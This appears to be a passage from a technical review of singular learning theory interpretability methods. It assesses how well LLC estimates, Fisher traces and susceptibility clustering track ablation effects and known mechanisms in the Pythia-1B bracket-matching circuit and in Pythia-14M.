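Here τ is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the estimate penalises a rise in divergence. If every m_i is far below 1, q is about ½ Σ m_i, which is proportional to the Fisher trace. If an m_i is far above 1, that direction adds almost ½, however steep it is. The estimate is then close to a count of constrained directions, and in theory it approaches the LLC as τ grows.

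In Pythia-1B the count never settled. At high τr², each tenfold increase raised it about fourfold, because the curvatures ran from large to tiny without a gap between constrained and free directions. There was therefore no single number to report as a component's LLC, and Ji and colleagues used the count at τr² = 10⁶. At τr² = 10, by contrast, their sampled estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put things in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

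Singular learning theory is most useful for directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, as u⁴ does. Inside the permitted region, corrections for such directions were tiny, typically 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10⁴. The trace and the count therefore summarize the same curvatures but differ in how much weight they give to steep directions.

### What the Fisher trace tracks

There is good reason to expect the geometry to agree with ablation. Changing a component's weights affects the predictions only through the component's output, so inserting the changed output into the original model gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights. Ablation also replaces the component's output, but it makes a single large change by setting the output to zero, whereas the trace averages over small changes in all weight directions.

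At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimate and the ablation effect ranked the 144 components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64 (0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP layers). Ji and colleagues measured the ablation effect with the same divergence they used for the geometry.

They then correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace with changes in its ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for task loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of components. For a panel of 33 components, the median was 0.55 on both the first set of strings and a second set, so the association is not a product of one sample of strings.

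Most of this agreement, however, reflects changes shared across components. The traces of different components rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs. Each component's trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the median ablation effect of the whole model, almost the same as with the component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of another component chosen at random was 0.26. For 82% of components, the component's own effect still gave a higher correlation than these other pairings, so some of the signal is local.

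A component's trace can also change because of weights elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues measured this by building hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints. They attributed 44% of the change in trace to weights that mostly come after the component, 35% to weights before it, and 21% to the component's own weights. Traces rose late in training, even though changes to the components' own weights alone would have lowered them. A rising trace in one head is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is forming there.

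Whether the measure A_c for head 0 of layer 0 rises or falls during training depends on the units used for the disturbances to the weights. The researchers expressed each disturbance as a multiple of the typical weight size at the final checkpoint, so that a given multiple meant the same change in weights throughout training. In these units, A_c fell from 0.167 at the start of training to 0.054 at the end. In units of the typical weight size at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.010 to 0.054.

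A second measure, the gain Fisher, was much more specific. It is the curvature of the divergence along only the direction that scales a component's whole output up or down. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, and only 0.12 with the median effect across the model. But scaling an output down slightly is a weak form of ablation, so this close agreement is less surprising than the agreement between ablation and the Fisher trace. The gain Fisher has one practical advantage over ablation, which is that researchers don't have to choose a replacement for the removed output.

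### Eight heads that share a job

Ji and colleagues ablated the eight attention heads of layer 0 separately and together throughout training, which provides a direct test of redundancy. This table gives the resulting fall in the margin, where a negative number means the margin rose.

| Training step | All eight heads ablated together | Sum of the eight separate ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
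| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads together removed most of the model's margin of 3.55, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to almost nothing. By the end of training, the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects were much closer, but the intact model's margin was still 3.54. Like the regression network whose LLC fell late in training, Pythia-1B reorganised part of its internal structure while its margin ended up almost where it had been.

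The geometry of the separate heads showed no sign of following this shared role. When ablation effects were measured by the margin, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.03 with changes in the effect of the joint ablation and 0.22 with changes in the summed effects of the separate ablations. The uncertainty ranges of these two correlations overlap. The correlation with the separate effects was 0.71 when they were measured by the divergence, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 0.03.

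Disturbing all eight heads at once gave only a weak hint of their redundancy at step 32,000, when the ablations showed much more of it than at the final checkpoint. For a purely quadratic loss, the estimate for a group can't exceed the sum of the estimates for its members, and it falls below that sum when the heads constrain the same predictions. The joint estimate was only 2.1% below the sum at step 32,000, which is within the sampling error, and 5.8% below it at the final checkpoint (3.90 against 4.14).

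A small model from the same work helps explain this. Its output is a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Changing a by u and b by v gives a squared error of u²v², so changing both by 0.1 gives an error of 0.0001, whereas removing both gives an error of 1. Disturbing both together can in principle reveal the redundancy, but the effect is tiny unless the disturbance is large.

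The objection that ablation creates the effect also applies here, because Ji and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero. On a larger batch of synthetic strings, this cut the final model's margin by 1.78, while replacing each head's output with its average at that position cut it by only 0.14. Most of what the eight heads contributed to this task at the end of training was therefore a fixed output at each position, unrelated to the particular brackets. The damage from removing that output does not show that the heads jointly compute something about the string. Ji and colleagues did not publish this comparison for step 32,000, so it is unclear how much of the earlier redundancy would remain if the outputs were averaged instead of zeroed.

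An independent experiment on the same model suggests a similar gap between loss and internal effect. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), ablating nine heads in Pythia-1B together barely changed the mean loss on natural text but lowered the logit of the correct next token by 3.00. The paper attributes the stable loss to later components that compensate for the missing heads. This may be right, but a drop in one logit does not establish it, because lowering every token's logit by 3 would leave the probabilities, and hence the loss, unchanged. The margin between the correct token's logit and those of its rivals would be a safer measure.

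### A count that stops growing

The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, but it failed for the components in the circuit. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with changes in a component's own ablation effect, and 0.13 with the median effect across the model. The median correlation with a component's own effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but 0.09 for the 26 inside it. These correlations control for the Fisher trace, so the count added almost nothing to the trace for circuit components.

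Ji and colleagues conclude that the circuit components became more important along directions that the data already constrained. The formula for q makes this plausible. One direction contributes

q = ½ · m / (1 + m)

If m rises from 100 to 900, q increases by less than 1%, from 0.4950 to 0.4994, while the direction's contribution to the Fisher trace grows ninefold. The effect of ablation can grow just as fast. Suppose a model outputs a number with mean sθ and fixed noise, with θ = 1. The LLC is ½ for any nonzero s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a divergence of s²/2. Tripling s multiplies the curvature and the ablation effect by nine without changing the LLC.

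For a direction that starts out weak, by contrast, q grows about eightfold, from 0.005 to 0.041, when m rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The count can therefore register a new constraint forming but not an existing one strengthening. This may be why it worked better outside the circuit, where more of the change could have come from weak directions. The researchers did not follow individual directions from one checkpoint to the next, so this explanation is inferred from comparing the trace with the count.

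For someone using the LLC to monitor training, a plateau could mean that a mechanism has stopped developing, or that it is still growing along directions the count already includes. The LLC might also rise as many weak directions become constrained in components that contribute little to the behaviour of interest.

### Interactions between pairs of components

Single-component measures cannot detect when changing one component alters how the model responds to another. To measure such interactions, Ji and colleagues slightly scaled the outputs of two components at once and isolated the part of the response that neither component's own effect could produce. They call the size of this part the interaction curvature. Models with identical predictions and Fisher matrices can differ in interaction curvature, so it provides information that the trace and the count do not.

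They computed it at all checkpoints for 43 pairs in or near the circuit, 28 of which were pairs of layer-0 heads, and for 43 control pairs matched for component type and distance between layers. They compared it with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the two components' first-order effects could not explain. On three independent batches of strings, the median correlation was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 for the circuit pairs, and about 0.05 for the controls.

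The association is weak but fairly stable. It stayed positive whichever component's pairs the researchers left out, though it fell as low as 0.10. It could help rank candidate pairs, but not determine whether a particular pair interacts. Finding candidates is also difficult, because Pythia-1B has 10,296 possible pairs of components and the researchers used the known circuit to help choose their 43. A pairwise measure also can't directly capture redundancy among eight heads, where the effect may appear only after several heads are removed.

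### Brackets in natural text

At the final checkpoint, the correlation between geometry and ablation was 0.64 on synthetic strings but 0.16 on bracket contexts from natural text. Among the attention heads alone, the natural-text correlation was −0.18. The agreement on synthetic strings therefore does not carry over to the kind of text the model was trained to predict.

The natural sample has only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the matched synthetic sample. The model is also more accurate on natural text, choosing the right closing bracket 83.6% of the time, perhaps because surrounding words help. The researchers identified the circuit only on synthetic strings, but some of it seems to operate on natural text too, since deleting the stack directions lowered accuracy there to 58.2%.

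Ji and colleagues also checked whether full ablation was too drastic a test. Reducing each component's output by 1% gave a correlation of 0.19, so the disagreement appears even for small changes. Ablation tests the direction that shrinks the output, while the geometry covers all weight directions, most of which may have little to do with how the model normally uses the component.

The choice of units again had a large effect. When the researchers disturbed every weight by the same absolute amount instead of by a fraction of its typical size, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text and from 0.64 to 0.86 on synthetic strings. The theoretical LLC does not depend on this rescaling, but finite estimates do. A low correlation in one set of units could therefore mean either that the geometry had failed or that the units were badly chosen, and there is no accepted rule for choosing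 them.

The study is thorough, but it covers only one model and one artificial task. Bracket matching suits the test because its algorithm is known, which also makes it a poor guide to mechanisms that have no simple algorithm.

### How far the usual sampler moves the weights

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, the usual sampler for LLC estimates, is supposed to stay close to the trained weights. Ji and colleagues checked how far it moved in Pythia-1B. With their first settings, which had a very weak pull towards the starting point, the sampler moved a typical weight by almost five times its normal size. When they sampled the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 of a uniform guess over the model's 50,304 possible tokens. With the loss gradient removed from the sampler, the loss was 11.59, so random noise caused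 nearly all of the rise.

They then tried the settings from the sampler's reference software, which pull the weights harder towards their starting point. The displacement was still about three to seven times the normal weight size, and none of the chains ended in the region where predictions are preserved. Most of the estimates were also negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. This happened because the loss gradient gradually trained the model on the test strings, so the average loss fell below its starting value. Holding the weights close enough required a pull about 7,000 times stronger than the standard one, but the loss then had almost no influence and the sampler explored only random noise around the starting point. The researchers therefore rejected any disturbance that left the region instead of tuning the sampler.

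Independent evidence shows that the settings matter. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network repeatedly and found that the estimate varied log-linearly with the strength of the pull at several step sizes. They also warn that too small a step can freeze the sampler and give an estimate near zero. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers of this kind, had already cautioned that the standard method can return plausible but inaccurate results without obvious warning signs. It recommends a variant that adapts the step size to each weight. In estimates of the LLC of individual attention heads, this variant gave more consistent curves across step sizes and failed visibly when the steps were too large. Ji and colleagues describe only the standard method in their tests, so the variant remains untried on this circuit. Its steps might be more stable without being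 shorter, so the same check on distance would still apply.

The developers of the sampling method do not appear to have replied to the criticism, but they could reply that estimates from distant weights are still useful. In Pythia-1B, the estimates ranked the components in a similar order on synthetic and natural brackets, with a median correlation of 0.89 across 12 checkpoints. All eight heads of layer 0 were among the 23 highest-ranked components at the end of training, which would have pointed an analyst towards an important group. The estimates also tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the matching opening bracket (0.46 after the usual controls), which none of the local measures did.

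But those estimates then measure how much large-scale destruction of a component harms the model, not the geometry near the trained weights. Their relationship with the distance representation also vanished when the researchers compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints (0.02), so it can't show when the representation formed. The criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the LLC results for much smaller models, such as the 3-million-parameter one, where the curves matched head types that researchers had assigned on other evidence. Measuring how far the sampler moves the weights in those models would show whether their estimates are local.

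### Verdict for bracket matching

Ji and colleagues computed the mean loss on closing brackets at every checkpoint, mainly as a control. It was only weakly correlated with the formation of the distance representation (−0.37, or 0.11 after they removed the trend over time). They do not report the mean loss on ordinary text, where closing brackets are rare enough that the growth of this circuit would be hard to see. The equal margins at steps 32,000 and 143,000 suggest that a loss curve could also miss the change in how the computation was divided among the layer-0 heads, but the margin and the loss are different measures, and nobody has made that comparison.

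Per-token loss curves are untested on this circuit. The 5,475 scored positions and 154 checkpoints would be enough to cluster the curves and check whether the clusters follow nesting depth or the distance to the matching opening bracket. The clusters might show when the model learned to handle harder strings but, as in the name circuit, they could not show which heads are redundant.

This is the most direct test of the LLC so far, and the results were mixed. The Fisher trace followed the ablation effect, but largely because both followed a trend common to the whole model. Its sum over the eight layer-0 heads did not follow their joint role. The count was more specific to each component but did not reflect the growth of the circuit's components. The study does not measure how well geometry alone would have identified the 26 components, which is the most important test for finding unknown mechanisms.

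Nobody appears to have computed susceptibilities for this circuit. Susceptibilities rely on similar sampling, so in a model of this size researchers would first have to check that the disturbed copies still make nearly the same predictions. A susceptibility for one layer-0 head would probably also miss what the eight heads do together, for the same reason that ablating one head does. Treating the eight heads as one component might avoid this, and the ranking from the distant samples had already singled them out. The public checkpoints allow researchers to test whether the group's susceptibilities would separate closing brackets from other tokens at step 32,000, when ablating the heads one at a time showed almost nothing.

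## Pythia-14M and what a survey by susceptibilities leaves out

Ji and colleagues started with a circuit they understood and checked whether the local geometry followed it. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon and colleagues instead computed susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, a smaller model of the same family, grouped tokens with similar values, and only then looked at what each group had in common. They found 510 groups, where earlier work with susceptibilities had found a handful. Nobody has measured what share of the model's mechanisms these groups represent, although the large number suggests that the method has found most of what the model does.

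### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

The sample contains 60,000 tokens from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, including computer code, patents, court opinions, emails and automatically generated maths problems. Each token comes with the text before it. For every token, Gordon and colleagues estimated 32 susceptibilities, one for how strongly each component's effect on the mean loss covaries with the loss on that token. Each token is therefore a point in a 32-dimensional space.

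They rescaled each component's values to the same mean and spread, then subtracted from each token its average over the 32 components. Next they linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer tokens. A good cluster is a set of tokens with heavy links to one another and light links to everything else. Its conductance measures this:

conductance = (weight of the links that leave the set) / (total weight of the links at each member, added up)

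If the links of a set's members have a total weight of 100, and the links that leave the set have a total weight of 10, the conductance is 0.1. A random set of tokens has a conductance of about 1 because almost all its links leave the set.

The algorithm starts at a random token and simulates a random walk along the links, with a small chance of jumping back to the start at each step. It ranks the tokens by how often the walk visits them, then cuts the ranking where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance. If fewer than 20 tokens are above the cut, the algorithm rejects the starting token as isolated. If the set includes more than 99% of the tokens the walk reached (usually about 10,000), the starting token is in the dense main body of the data, and the algorithm discards all the tokens it reached. Any other set becomes a cluster.

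The clusters separate uses of the same token and bring together different tokens with the same use:

| Token | Cluster | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | C15, C57 | Multiplication in algebra |
| Asterisk | C504 | Marker for italic text |
| Opening bracket | C81 | After the name of a function |
| Opening bracket | C241 | Before an option in a multiple-choice question |
| 00 | C389 | Minutes in a time of day |
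| 00 | C65 | Part of a hexadecimal number |
| h, u, y, o, w | C58 | Variable names after a multiplication sign |
| thus, therefore, hence | C424 | Logical connection between clauses |

A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. They also checked 30 random tokens from each of twelve clusters. In eleven clusters, at least 75% of the tokens clearly fitted the theme, and in seven, more than 90% did. Nobody could describe two of the 510 clusters, C84 and C201. Those would be natural places to look for a mechanism that nobody has thought of, but Gordon and colleagues did not investigate them.

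As a control, Gordon and colleagues removed the loss from the sampler, so that it disturbed the weights with random noise alone. The same procedure then gave 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens instead of 976, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore adds information. This partly addresses the finding by Ji and colleagues that noise overwhelmed the standard sampler in Pythia-1B. Gordon and colleagues used the variant with adaptive steps, which Ji and colleagues had not tried, but do not report how far it moved the weights.

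### Clusters as shared patterns in the text

To explain why clusters form, Gordon and colleagues use a decomposition of the data that Chen and Murfet proposed. It starts from a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every token, where each entry is the probability that the token follows the context. A singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns, called modes, each of which pairs a set of weights on contexts with a set of weights on tokens.

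In their worked example, three contexts all end in a full stop:

| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

This table has two modes. One adds the two continuations and weights all three contexts equally. The other contrasts the continuations, with positive weight on the capitalised word and context 1, and negative weight on the newline and context 2. Context 3 has no weight in the contrast because it does not help tell the two continuations apart.

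The susceptibilities of token y in context x are then a sum over modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

The coefficient s_αβ(xy) is the weight of the context in mode α multiplied by the weight of the token in mode β, and it depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair of modes, and χ̄ is the same for every token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their coefficients are similar, so their susceptibilities are too. If the model does not respond to some mode, tokens that differ only in that mode have the same susceptibilities.

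This plausibly explains why clusters exist, but linking a cluster to a particular mode is a hypothesis. Computing the modes of real text would require the true probability of every token after every context, which nobody knows. Even in the small example, clusters and modes do not correspond one to one. A capitalised word after context 1 and a newline after context 2 have the same coefficient in the contrast mode, because the two negative weights have a positive product. Only the mixed terms, which combine the contexts of one mode with the tokens of the other, separate the two cases. In Pythia-14M, newlines after full stops and capitalised words after full stops do fall into different clusters.

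A mode is also a pattern in text, so it need not correspond to a single mechanism in the network. One induction circuit can continue names, citations and code, and several mechanisms can contribute to a single pattern. The 510 clusters could therefore reflect more than 510 mechanisms or far fewer.

### Patterns that are too rare for the sample

The smallest cluster that Gordon and colleagues examine in detail has 60 tokens, mostly dashes between parts of a sentence. That is one token in 13,000. Much rarer patterns run up against the minimum size of 20:

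| Frequency of the pattern | Expected examples among 780,000 tokens | Chance of at least 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13,000 | 60 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 39,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.8 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.78 | Practically zero |

A mechanism that the model uses on one token in a million has a 46% chance of not appearing in the sample at all. Even a mechanism with 20 examples in the sample may be missed, because each token is linked to its 45 nearest neighbours, and at least 26 of those links must go outside a group of 20. The weighting reduces the influence of distant neighbours, but small groups are still at a disadvantage.

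These frequencies refer to the sample, which gives 13 subsets of the Pile equal weight regardless of size. The Enron emails are a small part of the Pile but one thirteenth of the sample, and at least eight clusters concern details such as the word "enron" after the @ sign. This weighting makes some rare patterns easy to find, but patterns from subsets outside the 13 may be missing.

How much rarity matters depends on how many of a model's skills are rare. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes that models learn discrete skills, or quanta, and that the k-th most common one helps with a share of tokens proportional to

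k^−(1+α)

Its theory equates α with the rate at which the loss falls as models grow, which was about 0.083 for the Pythia family. With that value, the 1,670th most common skill helps with about one token in 39,000, and all the rarer skills together account for about half of all tokens. The calculation assumes that each token depends on one skill, which may not hold for most tokens. Pythia-14M is also small, so it will have learned only some of the rare skills. Larger models will have learned more, so a sample of fixed size should miss more skills as models grow.

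### Tokens that belong to no cluster

The 510 clusters average 976 tokens, so they hold at most 498,000 tokens, or 64% of the sample. At least 36% of the tokens are therefore in no cluster. The main body that the algorithm sets aside consists of tokens with many close neighbours, so they are not left out because they are rare. For example, full stops at the end of ordinary sentences form a region large enough to label on Gordon and colleagues' map of the susceptibilities, but no cluster corresponds to it.

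Gordon and colleagues' statement that each token belongs to exactly one cluster is inconsistent with these rejections. The algorithm as printed also allows a later cluster to include tokens from an earlier one. Some patterns appear twice in the list, such as "States" after "United" (C373 and C447), so the number of distinct patterns is somewhat below 510.

Assigning each token to a single cluster also suits only tokens that depend on a single skill. To predict the tag name that closes an HTML link, a model has to recognise that a tag is closing and recall which tag was open. One cluster (C217) covers the names in closing tags, and Gordon and colleagues point out that it follows from a chain of other clusters, for opening brackets, tag names and attributes. They suggest that such chains reflect interacting structure inside the model, but they did not ablate components to test this.

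### The average that the clustering removes

In Pythia-14M, the first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance in the susceptibilities. Subtracting each token's average susceptibility over all components removes roughly the same variation. Gordon and colleagues remove it because it would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. They describe it as common to all tokens, but a principal component always captures some way in which tokens differ.

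Suppose one token has a susceptibility of −2 for every component and another has +2 for every component. Subtracting each token's mean leaves both with zeros everywhere, so they look identical. A token with −5 for one head and −2 for the rest ends up at −2.9 for that head and 0.1 for the others, so its dependence on that head is still visible. The subtraction therefore favours mechanisms confined to a few components and removes any that involve the whole network about equally. In the 3-million-parameter model, Baker and colleagues interpreted the leading principal component as a trace of word segmentation, which would be a real skill that involves the whole network about equally.

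### MLP layers and larger models

According to the main text of *Towards Spectroscopy*, the components are attention heads, in which case the survey would leave out everything that happens in MLP layers. But the component counts in its appendix are too high for that:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Components | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 24 | 32 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 6 | 48 | 56 | 358 |
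| Pythia-70M | 6 | 48 | 56 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 144 | 158 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 384 | 410 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 384 | 410 | 249 |

In all six models, the number of components equals the number of heads plus the number of layers plus two, so Gordon and colleagues probably also measured each MLP layer, the embedding and the output weights. But each MLP layer has only one number per token, which combines the effect of a mechanism in a few neurons with that of everything else in the layer. A job that several heads share, like that of the first-layer heads in Pythia-1B, could also be missing from each head's susceptibility.

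The larger models gave 241 to 358 clusters, fewer than Pythia-14M, although they predict text better. Most of their patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more components, and larger models respond to more modes, which blurs the boundaries between clusters. They expect that recovering more structure may require breaking each susceptibility vector into several patterns instead of assigning it to one group. If their explanations are right, the number of clusters is a poor measure of how many mechanisms a model has.

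They also tested whether the Pythia-14M clusters hold together in the larger models, by using the larger models' susceptibilities to measure the conductance of the same sets of tokens. The conductance stayed well below the value of about 1 for random sets. This is good evidence that the clusters are not artifacts of one small model, but it gives no information about mechanisms that exist only in the larger ones.

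### Why the 50.8% match is not coverage

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn from a model's activations. They found no trained dictionaries for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three middle layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each. They examined up to 30 tokens from each cluster. A feature matched the cluster if, on at least 80% of those tokens, its activation was in the top tenth for the surrounding 60 or so tokens. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

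This figure is the share of clusters that match a sparse autoencoder feature, so if it measures coverage at all, it measures the autoencoders' coverage of the clusters. If a method found ten clusters in a model with 1,000 patterns, and all ten matched a feature, its match rate would be 100% but its coverage would be 1%. The appendix on the comparison doesn't report how many features match a cluster, and this can't be calculated from the published list, which records at most one of the 98,304 features for each cluster.

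Some of the matches also look accidental. Feature 18262 of layer 4 is listed as the match for four clusters: consecutive newlines in legal documents, newlines in line-wrapped legal text, negations such as "don't", and hyphens in dates. The researchers checked each matched feature against 20 other clusters chosen at random, but a feature that responds to four of the 510 clusters would usually pass this check.

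Counting in the other direction would still not be enough, since a dictionary of features is not an independent list of mechanisms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the known problems of sparse autoencoders include features that never activate, duplicated features and features that change between training runs. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M before and after the model was trained, and both sets explained about the same share of the variance in its activations. Regularities in the text can therefore produce features even in a model that has learned nothing. Those autoencoders differ from the ones in the cluster comparison, so the result is a reason for caution but does not refute the matches.

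Coverage would be the share of independently known mechanisms that the clusters include. No one has established such a list for Pythia-14M, but comparing the cluster descriptions with mechanisms known from other transformers gives a rough idea:

| Mechanism known from other models | Closest descriptions among the 510 clusters |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a plural subject | Plural verbs after plural nouns (C130) |
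| Matching closing brackets | Several groups of closing brackets, none described by nesting |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | None |
| Choosing the indirect object's name | Names and other capitalised words after prepositions (C79) |
| Copy suppression | None |

Induction is the most surprising gap, because Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to separate an induction circuit in a model less than a quarter of the size. Continuations of repeated sequences may lie in the main body or be spread over many clusters whose descriptions mention only the tokens. Gordon and colleagues had already labelled these continuations as one of ten token categories, so they could count how many fall into each cluster. The two gaps do not prove that the method failed, because Pythia-14M may lack some of these mechanisms.

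### What researchers have claimed

The earliest and boldest claim is in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, where Michaud and colleagues write that "we auto-discover quanta", meaning indivisible computational modules that, for example, retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm. Their method groups tokens with similar loss gradients. They assume that a model's skills can be listed, so coverage is well defined in their theory. But these groups of tokens are not themselves modules, and Michaud and colleagues call their evidence about how often models use each quantum tentative. According to Gordon and colleagues, Michaud's team did not publish the full set of clusters and noted that most of them involve predicting the same token.

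Baker and colleagues write that their analysis "automatically identifies" the roles of attention heads and structures such as the induction circuit, although recognising that circuit required prior knowledge.

Gordon and colleagues claim that Pythia-14M "has internalized responses to hundreds of patterns", and their clusters support this. They go further in saying that separate clusters for two uses of an opening bracket suggest different computational mechanisms, which they did not test. In their conference abstract, they write that susceptibilities and sparse autoencoders "recover similar structure". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they warn against "overinterpreting the match rate" and say that the comparison does not establish a one-to-one correspondence.

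The paper lists several limits of its survey. It covers only the Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, and other clustering settings could move the boundaries between clusters. The features came from a different model, and nobody has yet tried the method on the largest systems. The paper recommends the method as a complement to existing ones and does not claim that it finds most mechanisms. However, the list omits the limits that matter most for coverage, which are rare patterns and the third of the tokens that have no cluster.

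*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), by other researchers, describes the work in similarly modest terms, as sorting tokens "into interpretable groups". It also points out that susceptibilities are averages over disturbed copies of a network, so they do not show what the network would do if training continued.

### Tests where the answer is known

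The existing tests have too few targets to estimate coverage. Susceptibilities separated one induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model, and in the bracket networks they differed between two rules. Finding one mechanism out of one is compatible with almost any coverage. The LEGO experiment had a full list of skills, but it clustered training histories instead of susceptibilities, and its score measured how many examples landed in the right group, not how many skills had their own group.

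Michaud and colleagues have already trained suitable networks with many planted skills, to test their theory of scaling. The networks were trained on 500 tasks, each of which asks whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd number of 1s. The tasks' frequencies follow a power law, and the loss on each task falls at its own time. The rarest task appears in about one input in 17,400, so a sample of 780,000 inputs would include it about 45 times. That sample would be large enough, so if researchers clustered a network's susceptibilities and found no cluster for a task, the signal or the clustering would probably be at fault. The networks have a single hidden layer, so researchers would have to treat groups of neurons as the components. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as finding a task, and check how often random groups would meet that criterion.

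For a language model, the list has to come from circuits that researchers established by ablation and similar tests. If a survey found 16 of 20 such circuits, its coverage would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. Coverage of all mechanisms would probably be lower, because known circuits tend to be common and easy to isolate.

### Verdict for Pythia-14M

Nobody seems to have compared the mean loss with the formation of these clusters, and averaging would hide the smaller ones.

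Per-token loss curves are also untested here. Researchers could use the public Pythia checkpoints to test whether loss falls at the same time on the tokens in a cluster, and whether clustering the curves recovers the same groups. Agreement would suggest that measurements that need much less compute are enough for some patterns.

The same sampling runs should also give the LLC of each component, but Gordon and colleagues do not report it. Even if they did, 32 numbers could not distinguish hundreds of patterns.

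Susceptibilities detected many real regularities in how Pythia-14M responds to text, including differences between uses of the same token, without a list of behaviours to look for. In a sample of 780,000 tokens, drawn equally from 13 subsets of the Pile, susceptibilities for 32 of the model's components gave 510 clusters, nearly all with a recognisable theme. At least a third of the tokens belong to no cluster, and patterns rarer than about one token in 39,000 are likely to be missing. The share of the model's mechanisms that the clusters reflect has not been measured, because the survey had no independently established mechanisms to compare them with.
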